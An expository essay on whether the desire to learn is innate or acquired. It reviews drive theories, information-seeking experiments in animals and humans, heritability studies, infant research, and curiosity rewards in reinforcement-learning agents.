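In the 1950s, Daniel Berlyne proposed that something new triggers curiosity, an internal response that acts as a drive to explore it. In his theory, exploring the new thing reduces the drive, and this reduction rewards whatever action brought the animal to it. Zuckerman, in *Theoretical background*, describes the belief in a primary curiosity drive as one of three lines of thought that together challenged drive-reduction theory in the 1950s. Supporters of this idea traced the drive to novel stimuli or to tensions within the brain rather than to a bodily deficit.

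Berlyne also distinguished several types of curiosity, which Kidd and Hayden (2015) describe in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*. He separated *perceptual* curiosity, a drive toward new sights and sounds, from *epistemic* curiosity, a drive for knowledge that he thought belonged mostly to humans. He also separated *specific* curiosity, a desire for a particular piece of information, from *diversive* curiosity, a general desire for stimulation like the one that comes with boredom. A monkey working at a latch shows specific curiosity, and a rat that prefers an unfamiliar part of the maze shows diversive curiosity. Only some of this is a desire to learn as defined here, because a bored animal may want something to happen without caring whether it learns anything.

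Brown compared Berlyne's curiosity drive with a learned expectation of food and found that they behave in opposite ways. The expectation grows stronger each time the animal is rewarded with food, and fades when the food stops coming. Curiosity about an object fades while the object is still there, because the animal gets used to it. After a rest the animal's interest returns, though seldom as strongly as before. Brown inferred that Berlyne's curiosity response would have to be instinctive, because only novel things arouse it and an animal can't have learned a response to something it has never met.

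The fading of interest rules out a secondary drive attached to one object, but not one attached to novelty itself. An animal that has never met a particular object may still have learned about unfamiliar objects in general. If a young monkey has often found food or something fun among things it did not recognise, it could come to approach whatever looks unfamiliar and to lose interest as the thing becomes familiar. Its behaviour would then follow the same curve as Berlyne's drive.

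In *Motivation reconsidered*, the psychologist Robert White (1959) tried to move away from drives like hunger altogether. He made competence the central idea, proposing that animals and people have an urge to deal effectively with their surroundings, which he called effectance motivation. According to *Effectance motivation* (2021), he argued that bodily deficits, secondary reward and the reduction of anxiety could not adequately explain exploration, play and mastery. Competence explains the puzzle experiments better than the window experiments, because a monkey that undoes a latch gains some control over the world, while one that looks at a toy train gains only a view of it.

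White's paper had a long influence. Deci and Ryan (2000) trace the idea of intrinsic motivation partly to the drive theorists' difficulty with exploration and play, and cite White. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) gives a similar history, in which exploring appeared to be its own reward. This account describes the motive's role well but does not settle where the motive comes from.

In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) judged that the theories of this period neither adequately explained why people voluntarily seek out curiosity nor identified the situations that produce it. The first failure is a serious problem for the view that curiosity is a drive in Hull's sense. If curiosity is an uncomfortable tension, people should avoid whatever causes it, but they seek it out, for example by buying detective novels. Loewenstein also thought that the theories had overlooked how intense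 curiosity can be, how quickly it passes and how often the answer disappoints.

He proposed instead that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in their knowledge. This explains why a question can make someone curious about something they had never thought about. It also keeps part of Hull's theory, since the gap is unpleasant and closing it brings relief. It doesn't establish whether people are born with this discomfort or learn it.

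### Paying for information that changes nothing

Kidd and Hayden raise the possibility that a monkey that works for a chance to look around, as Butler's monkeys did, may assume that what it sees will help it to act. More recent experiments largely remove this problem by offering information that can't help the animal.

In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka gave monkeys a choice between two gambles. Both gave either a large or a small drink, with equal probability, 2.25 seconds later. The only difference was that one gamble came with an immediate signal of which drink was coming. The signal couldn't change the size or timing of the drink, so its value under Good's theorem was zero, but the monkeys reliably chose the gamble that came with it.

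The monkeys faced this choice repeatedly, so they had ample chance to learn that the signal didn't affect what they got. This makes it unlikely that they mistook it for useful information, though they could still have been following a habit.

The two researchers also recorded from dopamine neurons, which respond when a reward, or the prospect of one, is better than the animal expected. These cells became more active at the prospect of either early information or a larger drink. In 2011 Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka reported on the lateral habenula, a brain region whose cells respond when an outcome is worse than expected. They used an option that sometimes gave a valid signal and sometimes a worthless one, and the cells responded to an unexpected loss of information much as they did to an unexpected loss of a drink.

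The recordings show that the brain treats information as a kind of reward, which is good evidence that the monkeys wanted it. But dopamine neurons also respond to sights and sounds that an animal has learned to associate with food or drink, so their activity can't show whether the monkeys were born wanting information or learned to want it.

Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin then measured how much monkeys would give up for the signal. They varied the size of the drinks until a monkey was indifferent between the gamble with the signal and the gamble without it. Kidd and Hayden report that the monkeys valued the information at about 25 percent of the value of the drink. The monkeys would also give up more for the signal when the drinks at stake were larger.

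A signal that settles a 50–50 question carries the same amount of information whether the prize is large or small, so an animal that wanted only to reduce its uncertainty should give up the same amount for it in both cases. The second finding therefore suggests that the monkeys cared about knowing what they were going to get. But their preference could also be explained without any interest in knowledge. A signal that always comes before a large drink becomes a secondary reward, like the bell before a dog's dinner. The informative gamble produces this pleasant signal half the time and a disappointing one the other half. If the pleasant signal attracts the monkey more than the disappointing one puts it off, the monkey will prefer that gamble, and the preference will grow with the size of the drink.

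Pigeons may also give up food for information. In experiments by Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall, pigeons chose an option that paid two food pellets on average over one that paid three, as long as the poorer option came with a signal that reliably showed whether food was coming. Zentall compared the pigeons to human gamblers, a comparison that suggests they may have been attracted by the sight of a winning signal rather than by the knowledge it gave them.

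The human experiments are easier to interpret as evidence of curiosity, because the answers often have nothing to do with a prize. Min Jeong Kang and colleagues showed people trivia questions and asked how curious they were about each answer. Curiosity was lowest when people had no idea of the answer or were already sure of it, and highest when they had a guess but little confidence in it. This is roughly what Loewenstein's theory implies, since people need to know a little about a subject to notice what they don't know. People were willing to pay for the answers even though they could have found them for free after the session. In other experiments, people have accepted the risk of an electric shock to satisfy their curiosity. They have also asked for information that then made them feel worse, which is hard to explain as a preference for pleasant signals.

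Researchers disagree about whether curiosity itself feels good. In Kang's study, curiosity was accompanied by activity in a part of the brain that also responds when people anticipate rewards. Marieke Jepma and colleagues made people curious with blurred photographs and found activity in regions that respond to, among other things, unpleasant conditions. Reward regions became active only when people saw what the picture was. Both results are compatible with a desire for the answer, because a desire can feel good or bad. Hunger, for example, can be pleasant while dinner is cooking and miserable when there is no food.

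People also favour new things when newness is unrelated to reward. Bianca Wittmann and colleagues had people choose repeatedly among four pictures, some of them already familiar. Each picture paid off at its own rate, regardless of its familiarity, but people chose the unfamiliar ones more often. The researchers could describe the choices by adding a fixed bonus to the value of a new picture, a method that designers of artificial agents also use.

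### Knowledge as a learned reward

The psychologist Kou Murayama has proposed that learning builds up much of the desire to learn. In his account, someone notices a gap in their knowledge, looks for the answer and is rewarded by finding it. They then expect more reward from finding things out, so they are more willing to look next time. The new knowledge also lets them notice further gaps. Curiosity grows by the same process that makes a rat return to a lever that has given it food, with knowledge as the reward instead of food.

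A standard formula for reward learning shows what this account needs. Let V be how rewarding someone expects it to be to find something out, and r how rewarding it turns out to be. After each discovery the expectation changes to

V + α(r − V)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. If V starts at 0, r is 1 and α is 0.2, the expectation rises to 0.2 after one discovery, 0.36 after two and about 0.67 after five. If r is 0, the expectation stays at 0 however many discoveries the person makes.

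The loop can strengthen a desire to learn but can't start one, because the first discoveries must be rewarding for some other reason. Animals and people may be born with a slight liking for new knowledge, which experience then builds on. Alternatively, the early reward may come from elsewhere, such as the food a young animal finds or the attention a child gets for asking a question, and knowledge then becomes rewarding by association. Hull's followers would have accepted the second explanation. Under the first, the innate part could still be small, and most of the difference between a curious adult and an incurious one could come from what happened when each of them found things out.

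Murayama's account would explain why the student kept reading chemistry after her exam, and it suggests how past learning could explain the results of the choice experiments. The animals worked, waited or gave something up for information that brought no other reward, but all of them had been learning for months or years before the experiments. Butler's monkeys had probably seen their food come in from the laboratory on the other side of the door, and Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's monkeys had seen each signal followed by a drink many times. To separate an inborn liking for information from an acquired one, researchers have to control what an animal experiences from early in life, or compare animals that differ in their genes but not in their upbringing.

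## Heredity, rearing and early development

Biologists try to separate inborn curiosity from acquired curiosity by comparing relatives, to see whether those that share more genes also explore in more similar ways, and by comparing members of one species that grew up in different conditions. Psychologists study infants, who have had much less time than adults to learn that finding things out is useful.

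### What heritability measures

Geneticists sum up a comparison of relatives in one number, the heritability. This is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic differences. The version that most animal studies use is

h² = V_A / V_P

where V_P is the variance of the trait, meaning the average squared distance of individuals from the population's mean, and V_A is the part of that variance that comes from genes whose effects simply add up. The result lies between 0 and 1.

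Researchers can't measure V_A directly, so they infer it by comparing relatives in a family tree. Full siblings share half of their variable genes on average, half-siblings a quarter and first cousins an eighth. If novelty seeking had a heritability of 0.4, and relatives were alike only because of their genes, the scores of full siblings would correlate at about 0.2 and those of half-siblings at about 0.1. In practice, researchers use software to find the heritability that best fits the resemblances between all pairs in the tree. Relatives often share a home as well as genes, which can inflate the estimate. Comparing animals with the same father but different mothers helps reduce this bias, because they share genes without sharing a mother's care.

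A trait can be innate and still have a heritability near zero. Discover's *Who knows heritability and what do they know* gives the example of the number of fingers on a human hand. Genes specify it, but nearly everyone has the same number, so there is almost no variation to explain. Similarly, if every monkey inherited the same liking for new things and only upbringing made some more curious than others, the heritability of curiosity would be zero.

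A learned trait can also be heritable. Suppose some young monkeys are stronger climbers because of their genes, find more fruit in unfamiliar trees, and so learn to like unfamiliar places. Curiosity would then run in families even though every monkey had learned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* states that the methods used to estimate heritability provide no information about what causes a trait in an individual. They can help explain why some animals are more curious than others, but not why the species is curious at all.

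Heritability also depends on how much the animals' surroundings vary. If genes contribute 4 units of variance and upbringing contributes 6, heritability is 0.4. If breeders raise the next generation in nearly identical cages, so that upbringing contributes only 1 unit, heritability rises to 0.8 without any change in the genes.

### Novelty seeking in monkeys and wild birds

Fairbanks, Bailey and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental stress alters genetic regulation of novelty seeking in vervet monkeys*, studied 503 monkeys from a Los Angeles colony whose family tree covered eight generations. Once a year from 2006 to 2009, they placed an unfamiliar object just outside each group's fence and watched for 30 minutes. A monkey scored higher the sooner it came within a metre of the object and the longer it stayed there. The heritability of the scores was between 0.35 and 0.43 in each year. Monkeys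 raised by the same mother were not significantly more alike than their genes would predict, which makes it less likely that they learned from her how readily to approach new objects.

Early in 2008 the whole colony moved across the country to North Carolina. The staff there handled the monkeys, who also faced more noise, colder winters and changes of diet, more than three times as often. The average score fell from about 30 to about 13. In the second year, adults were still far less willing to approach the object, while juveniles had recovered completely.

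Genetic differences still influenced how adventurous the monkeys were after the move from Los Angeles to North Carolina, but largely different ones seem to have mattered at each site. Fairbanks and colleagues calculated a *genetic correlation*, which is 1 if the same genetic differences affect two scores and 0 if the genetic influences on them are unrelated. It was above 0.8 between two years at the same site but only 0.34 between the two sites, and the researchers could not rule out a true value of zero.

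The choice of objects may be part of the reason. The monkeys saw a cloth snake, a plastic tarantula, a plastic alligator and then a cloth snake again. A monkey that walks up to a snake may be more curious than its companions or just less afraid. The scores might mostly reflect interest in a calm place and fear in a stressful one, and different genes might influence each. This is a guess, because the scores can't separate interest from fear.

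The heritability of exploration may depend on age as much as on place. In *Exploratory behavior undergoes genotype–age interactions in a wild bird*, Class, Brommer and van Oers (2019) analysed 20 years of tests on great tits from a Dutch wood. Each bird entered an unfamiliar room with five artificial trees, and its movements were counted for two minutes. Heritability was 0.31 in birds under a year old but 0.15 in adults, which was not significantly different from zero.

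Genes may still matter in adult great tits, although their estimated share of the variance is smaller than in juveniles. The adult estimate is much less certain because the sample had about 4,000 juveniles but only about 900 adults. In one comparison of the two groups, the genetic variance did not differ significantly, while the variance from other sources was nearly twice as large in adults. The genetic share would then be smaller partly because adults differ more for other reasons, perhaps including their experiences. But a second analysis, which followed age in finer steps, found that the genetic variance fell during the first year. The genetic correlation between juvenile and adult scores was 0.22, but this estimate was so uncertain that Class and colleagues could not exclude either 0 or 1.

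In *Repeatable and heritable behavioural variation in a wild cooperative breeder*, Edwards, Burke and Dugdale (2017) put individual Seychelles warblers in a tent with three artificial trees and counted each bird's hops, flights and the trees it visited. They then added a pink toy on a branch and counted again. Heritability was 0.17 for exploring the tent and below 0.01 for the response to the toy.

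The data are too thin to conclude that curiosity about places is genetic and curiosity about objects isn't. The plausible range for heritability ran from almost 0 to 0.33 for the tent and from almost 0 to 0.37 for the toy, and the sample was large enough to reliably detect only heritabilities of about 0.25 or more. Individual birds were, if anything, more consistent in their response to the toy than to the tent. The estimates also depend heavily on which variation is included in the denominator. When Edwards and colleagues counted only the lasting differences between birds, leaving out measurement error and passing circumstances, the figure for the tent rose from 0.17 to 0.65.

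Birds that explored the tent more also tended to respond more to the toy, with a correlation of 0.51. The two tests probably measure overlapping things, but with a correlation of that size, a bird could still be keen on new places and indifferent to new objects. Together with the vervet results, this counts against a single curiosity trait that has one genetic basis and shows up equally in every test. "Curiosity" in these studies is more likely a mixture of interest, fear and general activity that changes with the animal's age, its surroundings and what it is exploring.

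### Genes in fish, motivation in twins

Family trees show that genes matter but don't identify which ones. Carolin Sommer-Trembo and her colleagues looked for specific genes in the cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika, about 240 species that descend from one ancestor. For *The genetics of niche-specific behavioral tendencies in an adaptive radiation* (2024), they released each of 702 wild-caught fish from 57 of these species into an unfamiliar pond and recorded how much of it the fish visited in 15 minutes.

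Munley (2024) reports in *Just keep exploring* that deep-bodied fish species living near the bottom explored more than slender species of the open water. Nearly 1,200 genetic variants were strongly associated with exploring. One that stood out lies in the stretch of DNA that controls how active the gene cacng5b is. Among the 43 species with available data, those in which this gene was less active in the brain explored more.

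An association across species could have many causes, since related species share habitats and body shapes as well as genes. The fish had also grown up in the wild, although Sommer-Trembo told ScienceAlert that the differences between species held up in the laboratory. The most convincing evidence therefore came from an experiment in which the team deleted a short piece of DNA next to the variant in one cichlid species. The edited fish explored more than unedited ones, which differences in upbringing can't easily explain.

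It is less clear why the deletion had this effect. The gene encodes a protein that regulates receptors brain cells use to signal to each other, and Munley notes that its role in behaviour is unknown. A fish that covers more of a pond may want to know what is there, or it may be less frightened or more restless. The unedited fish explored too, so the experiment shows that a gene can affect how much fish explore, but not that fish have a gene for wanting to learn.

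For humans, the usual method is to compare twins. Identical twins share practically all of their genes and fraternal twins about half of their variable ones, so researchers estimate heritability by doubling the difference between the two correlations:

h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

If identical twins correlated at 0.40 and fraternal twins at 0.20, heritability would be 0.40 and the effect of a shared home would be 2 × 0.20 − 0.40, or zero.

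Kovas, Garon-Carrier and colleagues (2015), in *Why children differ in motivation to learn*, studied motivation at school in more than 13,000 twins from six countries. According to a later twin study, *Reading Self-Perceived Ability, Enjoyment and Achievement*, the 2015 study estimated that genes explained about 40 percent of the differences in children's enjoyment of learning and in how able they thought they were. Experiences that twins in the same family did not share explained the rest.

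This is probably the closest large twin study to the subject, but enjoying mathematics lessons isn't the same as being curious. A child may enjoy a subject because she is good at it, and genes that affect ability would then affect enjoyment too. The absence of a family effect means only that growing up in the same home did not make twins more alike in this respect; parents could still have a strong effect on each child separately. In studies like this, the "unshared" portion also includes measurement error.

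### Wild and captive orangutans

Earlier studies found that wild orangutans hardly ever approach objects made of foreign materials, while captive ones explore much more readily. Schuppli, Nellissen and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans' curiosity*, therefore designed an object that wild orangutans might accept. They hung a hollow log in the canopy of a Sumatran forest, filled it with local honey and attached honeycomb to the outside. In 170 trials with 23 animals, the orangutans looked at the log in 68 percent of trials and approached it in 64 percent, but touched it in only 8 percent. When they did touch it, they used a tool nearly half the time.

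The orangutans seem to have been both interested and wary. Young animals looked at the log for almost four minutes on average, mothers for under two, and adult males for about half a minute. But the young were also more likely than the males to scratch themselves or make calls that usually signal distress. Schuppli and colleagues think this supports the view that attraction to new things, aversion to them and exploration are separate mechanisms, although they add that the young may have been more agitated because they went closer. The honey also complicates the results, since an animal may have approached because it was hungry. When fruit was plentiful, the orangutans looked at the log for longer but took longer to approach it.

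Captive and wild orangutans belong to the same genus, and zoo populations are only a few generations old, so genes are unlikely to explain much of the difference between them. Researchers have suggested several environmental causes. A captive orangutan doesn't have to search for food or watch for predators, so it has time to investigate things and runs little risk when it does. It also has more company than wild orangutans, which are semi-solitary. Schuppli and colleagues found that wild orangutans went closer to the log when a companion was approaching it too. Trusted animals may show that something is safe, and human keepers may do the same for captive apes. Captive orangutans explore more when they have more contact with humans and when they are housed in groups.

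If safety and free time merely let captive orangutans show an interest that wild orangutans also have, the interest could be innate, with fear and work usually hiding it. If captive orangutans have instead learned that whatever a keeper brings is harmless and often edible, captivity may have created much of the desire. The long looks at the log favour the first explanation, at least for the young. But both could be true, and comparing wild and captive animals doesn't separate the effects of how they grew up from the effects of how they live now.

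The vervets provide a little evidence here because they changed homes as adults. They had spent their early lives in calm surroundings but still lost most of their interest in new objects when conditions became stressful. A secure upbringing evidently did not prevent this, so some of the wariness of wild orangutans may also be a response to present danger. Giving young captive-born orangutans the same objects before and after release into a forest would test this.

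Schuppli and colleagues argue that young orangutans probably have an innate disposition to explore, because they have so much to learn. This is a reasonable account of why selection might favour early curiosity, but the age difference in their data doesn't show that the disposition is innate. A log full of honey is newer to a four-year-old than to its mother, and the mother may also have learned that unfamiliar objects are rarely worth exploring.

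### Apes, children and goldfish

If children seek out the unknown more than other apes do in the same test, the difference must come from human genes or human upbringing. In *Comparative curiosity*, Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2023) gave apes and children a choice between a small visible reward and a hidden one. The 21 captive apes chose between one grape under a see-through cup and two under an opaque cup. The 52 children, aged three and five, chose between one visible sticker and three hidden ones. After several trials, the experimenter revealed what was under a different opaque cup, then offered the original choice again. In another version, the experimenter told 72 children from the start that the game was about finding stickers.

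| | Chose the hidden reward at first | Chose it after seeing under another opaque cup |
|---|---|---|
| Apes | 16% | 68% |
| Children not told the aim | 41% | 56% |
| Children told to find stickers | 52% | 77% |

Sixteen of the 21 apes never looked under the opaque cup during the 16 trials of the first phase. Trying it once would have lost them at most one grape and could have gained them an extra grape on every later trial, so Good's reasoning favours looking. But that reasoning applies only to an animal that expects more trials and thinks the opaque cup might hold something, and the apes may have expected neither.

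Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano attribute the difference mainly to children's greater motivation to explore the unknown. They acknowledge that the apes may have been more averse to risk. Sánchez-Amaro told Discover that choosing the hidden cup carried no real risk of losing, because it was always the better option.

The children's figures suggest another explanation. Children who had not heard the aim chose the hidden option 41 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random. Even after finding the better reward of three stickers, they went back to the single visible sticker on almost half of the later trials. A child who wanted to know what was under the cup could have looked once and then kept taking the three stickers. The children may have cared less about stickers than apes care about grapes, or they may have enjoyed varying their choices. Their choices became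 more purposeful when they knew the aim, but finding stickers was then the task.

The comparison also confounds species with age and upbringing. The apes were mostly adults, with average ages in the twenties, while the children were preschoolers. Young apes are more curious about objects than old ones, according to *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions*, so a fairer test would use young apes. Even then, the apes would have grown up in a research centre and the children in families, so the result could not show whether genes or rearing caused any difference.

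Comparing more distant species can help show whether a desire to know is present at all. *To know or not to know* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments like Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's, in which an animal can choose to get an early signal about a reward it cannot change. Humans, monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings all prefer to get the signal, but goldfish do not.

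Goldfish showed no preference for the signal, although they also learn by association. This counts against the rival explanation that animals like the signal only because it is associated with food. The researchers who tested the goldfish inferred that some species have evolved a special mechanism for reducing uncertainty. This is some of the better evidence that part of the desire is built in, but it rests on a negative result in one species, which some detail of the test may have caused. Pigeons also lose interest when the signals give only bad news, which is unexpected if a mechanism for reducing uncertainty drives their preference.

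### Infants

Human infants are a better test of what comes early, because researchers can study them before school, language and most deliberate teaching. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano mention a finding that children attend most to things of intermediate complexity. The best-known evidence is a 2012 study in which Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin showed seven- and eight-month-old infants sequences of objects appearing on a screen. They used a mathematical model to estimate how surprising each event was, given the events before it. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising.

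Infants looked longest at moderately surprising events, whereas a simple taste for novelty should have made them look longest at the most surprising ones. This pattern fits an infant that attends to what it can learn from, since a predictable event teaches it little and a chaotic one may be too hard to make sense of. But infants could also be losing interest in very surprising events because they are tiring to follow. Looking is also only a borderline case of a desire to learn, as is an animal's turn toward a new sight.

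In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that appeared to pass through a solid wall or hang in the air without support. These infants then chose to explore that toy over a new one, but infants who had seen it behave normally did not. The infants tended to bang the toy if it had seemed to pass through the wall and to drop it if it had seemed to float.

An attraction to new objects does not easily explain this result, because the infants preferred a toy they had already seen. Banging or dropping the toy would also have given them information about the puzzle, which makes this one of the clearest signs of a desire to learn at any age. The weaker explanation is that the odd event drew their attention to the toy's hardness or its tendency to fall, and that infants simply bang or drop objects when they notice those properties.

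A behavior that appears early in life may still be learned. An 11-month-old has spent much of its life banging and dropping things, often with an adult who reacts, and may already have learned that odd events are worth a closer look. In Murayama's account, knowledge becomes rewarding through learning, and a few good experiences are enough to start that process. But an infant has had far fewer such experiences than Harlow's monkeys or an adult in a trivia experiment, so the younger the infant, the less a learned liking for knowledge can explain its curiosity.

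Jasmin Perez and Feigenson reported in 2021 that infants who looked longest at an impossible event at 11 months tended to look longest at a different one at 17 months, and that their parents later described them as more curious three-year-olds. These lasting differences might be genetic, or they might come from the first 11 months, since a family that rewards a baby's curiosity will probably still be rewarding it two years later. Giving the same test to identical and fraternal twins could help separate these explanations, but it would only explain why some infants find impossible events more interesting than others do. To learn why infants find them interesting at all, researchers would have to control what a learner experiences from the beginning, which they can't ethically do with children but can do with machines.

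## Agents given a reward for curiosity

Engineers can write curiosity into a program's reward. Because they specify this motive before the program learns anything, such programs are the clearest case of an innate desire to learn. They also show how much that desire can accomplish on its own.

Most designers add curiosity for a practical reason. When the task reward is hard to reach, a curiosity reward gives the program something to pursue along the way, as Nagel suggested curiosity does for animals. The usual form is

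total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward

where β is a weight that the designer chooses. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried a weight of 0.01 on five Atari games (old home video games that researchers use as tests) in which points are rare. The addition improved the score in four of them. Designers can also leave out the task reward, so that the program acts on curiosity alone. They usually write the curiosity formula by hand, though some researchers have a computer search for a good one.

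The same formula for a curiosity reward can serve many tasks because it doesn't depend on what the observations mean. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) treats this as the defining feature of intrinsic motivation, following a definition by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan. A designer can reward an agent for wrong predictions without knowing anything about the game, whereas rewarding it for picking up a key requires knowing that keys matter in that game.

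### Rewarding wrong predictions

The simplest curiosity reward is the size of the program's prediction errors. The program learns a *forward model*, which predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. After acting, the program compares the prediction with what it observes, and the error becomes its reward. Errors are usually largest where the program has little experience, so it goes there. As the model trains on the new observations, the errors shrink and the program moves on. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a reward of this kind in 1991. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026), a research agenda from September, credits him with the first formal methods for artificial curiosity.

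A program that had to predict every pixel of an image would stay curious about things it couldn't predict, even if they made no difference to it. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze, whose positions the program can't predict.

Their program therefore predicts only a summary of the image. One network turns each image s into a list of numbers, φ(s). Another gets the lists for two successive images and has to work out which action the program took between them. The two networks train together, so the list comes to include whatever helps to identify the action, such as the position of a wall, and has no reason to include the leaves. A third network predicts the next list from the current one and the chosen action. The reward is

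curiosity reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the next image, φ̂(s′) is the predicted list, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The constant η sets the scale.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, with a single reward at the goal. When the program started 270 steps from the goal by the shortest route, it learned to reach the goal every time, while the same program without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, the curious program succeeded in about two thirds of the training runs. The researchers also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and none of those programs reached the goal, which shows that the benefit came from rewarding errors and not just from extra reward.

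### The noisy television

A program rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck on anything it can't predict. The standard example is a television showing random noise. Suppose a program can watch a screen that turns black (0) or white (1) at random, or press a button that always opens a door (1). It starts certain that the screen will be white and gives the door a 50 percent chance of opening. Each round of practice halves the gap between its prediction and the best possible one, which is 1 for the door and 0.5 for the screen. The door's average squared error is the square of this gap. The screen's is 0.25 higher, because even the best prediction is always off by 0.5.

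| Rounds of practice | Error on the door | Error on the screen | Learning progress on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2500 | 0.5000 | |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 0.0156 | 0.2656 | 0.0469 |
| 3 | 0.0039 | 0.2539 | 0.0117 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.2500 | 0 |

If the reward is prediction error, the door yields about a third of a point in total, while the screen yields at least 0.25 in every round. Even a new door yields only 0.25 at first and less after that, so the program never earns more by leaving the screen. Learning progress is the fall in error from one round to the next, and it soon falls to almost zero for both. A program rewarded for progress would try each of them a few times and then look for something else.

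The behavior of the program at the screen does not quite fit the definition of a desire to learn, because it keeps choosing the screen but learns nothing from it. Its designer built in a reward for surprise, which leads to learning only where the surprises follow some pattern.

Pathak and colleagues' summary protects a program from noise that it can't influence, but not from noise that it can switch on. When random noise covered 40 percent of the image, their program still solved the maze, while a version that predicted pixels struggled. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the program an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training some of the programs reached the goal consistently.

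### Rewarding learning progress

Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding improvement instead of error, again in 1991, and Oudeyer, Kaplan and Verena Hafner used a measure of this kind in 2007. In its simplest form, which Belikov gives, the reward is

curiosity reward = ‖f_old(s, a) − s′‖ − ‖f_new(s, a) − s′‖

where f_old and f_new are the forward model before and after an update, and a is the action. This comes closer to a desire to learn, because the program earns nothing from a surprise that teaches it nothing. It also fits the infants who looked longest at moderately surprising events, whereas a reward for prediction error would have kept them watching the most surprising ones.

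Few designers have rewarded learning progress. Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, list 18 methods, of which nine reward model error or uncertainty and only three reward a gain in knowledge. The main reason is that progress is hard to measure. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. The program has to compare two versions of its model on the same experience, which takes extra memory and computation. An exact measurement would have to track how far each observation shifts the program's beliefs about every weight in the model, which is impractical for a large network.

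Chance also distorts the measurement. In the first round of the example, the program's prediction for the screen improves from 1 to 0.75. If the program checks this with a single look and the screen is white, the error has risen from 0 to 0.0625, so the program seems to have got worse. If the screen is black, the error has fallen from 1 to 0.5625, and the progress looks more than twice as large as it is. Only the average of the two is correct, and a program in a large world rarely meets the same situation often enough to take an average.

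Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, deal with this by training a second network to estimate the error that the old model would make, on average, in a given situation. The reward is

curiosity reward = g(o, a) − ε_new

where g is that estimate for observation o and action a, and ε_new is the new model's actual error. Both are on a logarithmic scale. They prove that this reward is zero only when the model has learned nothing, and that the simple difference can be negative even when it has learned something. The proof assumes that the noise follows the same bell curve everywhere, so the case for the method in other conditions rests on experiments.

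In one of these, a program drove a simulated car in a valley, and Hou and colleagues counted how many of 100 combinations of position and speed it visited. They then added an action that replaced the true observation with random numbers. Curiosity based on Pathak's summary covered 91 percent of the combinations without this noise but only 13 percent with it. Learning progress was the most robust of the seven methods compared, covering 77 percent without noise and 67 percent with it, but four of the others explored more when there was no noise. Each method was run only five times, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

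### Predicting a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took a cheaper route. They changed what the program has to predict so that chance plays no part in the answer. They created a network with random weights and never trained it. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x). The numbers mean nothing, but the same observation always produces the same list. A second network learns to predict these lists from the observations the program has met, and its error is the reward:

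curiosity reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error is small for observations like those the second network has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones, so it serves as a reward for novelty. Calculating this reward takes little computation, so the researchers could train on many copies of a game at once.

The noisy-television problem also arose by accident in their experiments. Their version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the labyrinth game that Nagel discussed, sometimes repeats the player's last action at random. A program rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would take it through, so its error stayed high. The random-network reward does not have this problem, because both rooms soon become familiar.

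A television with a large enough supply of new pictures can still trap such a program, because each picture is unfamiliar. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that, in tests on Atari games, random-network curiosity and Pathak's version both remained vulnerable when the program's own action set off the noise. A single random network also gives some observations extreme values, so two equally new things can start with different rewards. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) uses several random networks to make these starting rewards more even, and *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the numbers to be predicted from a normal distribution.

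### What programs have learned from curiosity

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues trained a program to play *Super Mario Bros.* on curiosity alone. It got through more than 30 percent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it earned nothing for doing so. It could not get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. A year later, Burda and colleagues used far more computation and reached 11 levels of the game. Their study covered 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Programs using Pathak's summary outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. When curiosity-driven programs controlled both paddles in the tennis game *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

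Programs often get a signal when a game ends, and in some games simply trying to postpone the end produces a high score. Burda and colleagues removed the signal to avoid reintroducing the task by accident. The programs still learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start, which they had seen many times and could predict well. Good's theorem describes how goals such as survival give an agent a reason to learn. Here, a built-in desire for new experience gave the programs a reason to survive, so self-preservation was emergent.

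These results show that a built-in drive can produce skill without any task reward. But the games may have made this easier than it would be in other settings. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers lay out levels to draw players forward, so new sights and points tend to come together. When they don't, curiosity can be useless for the task, and in a few games the curious program scored worse than random play.

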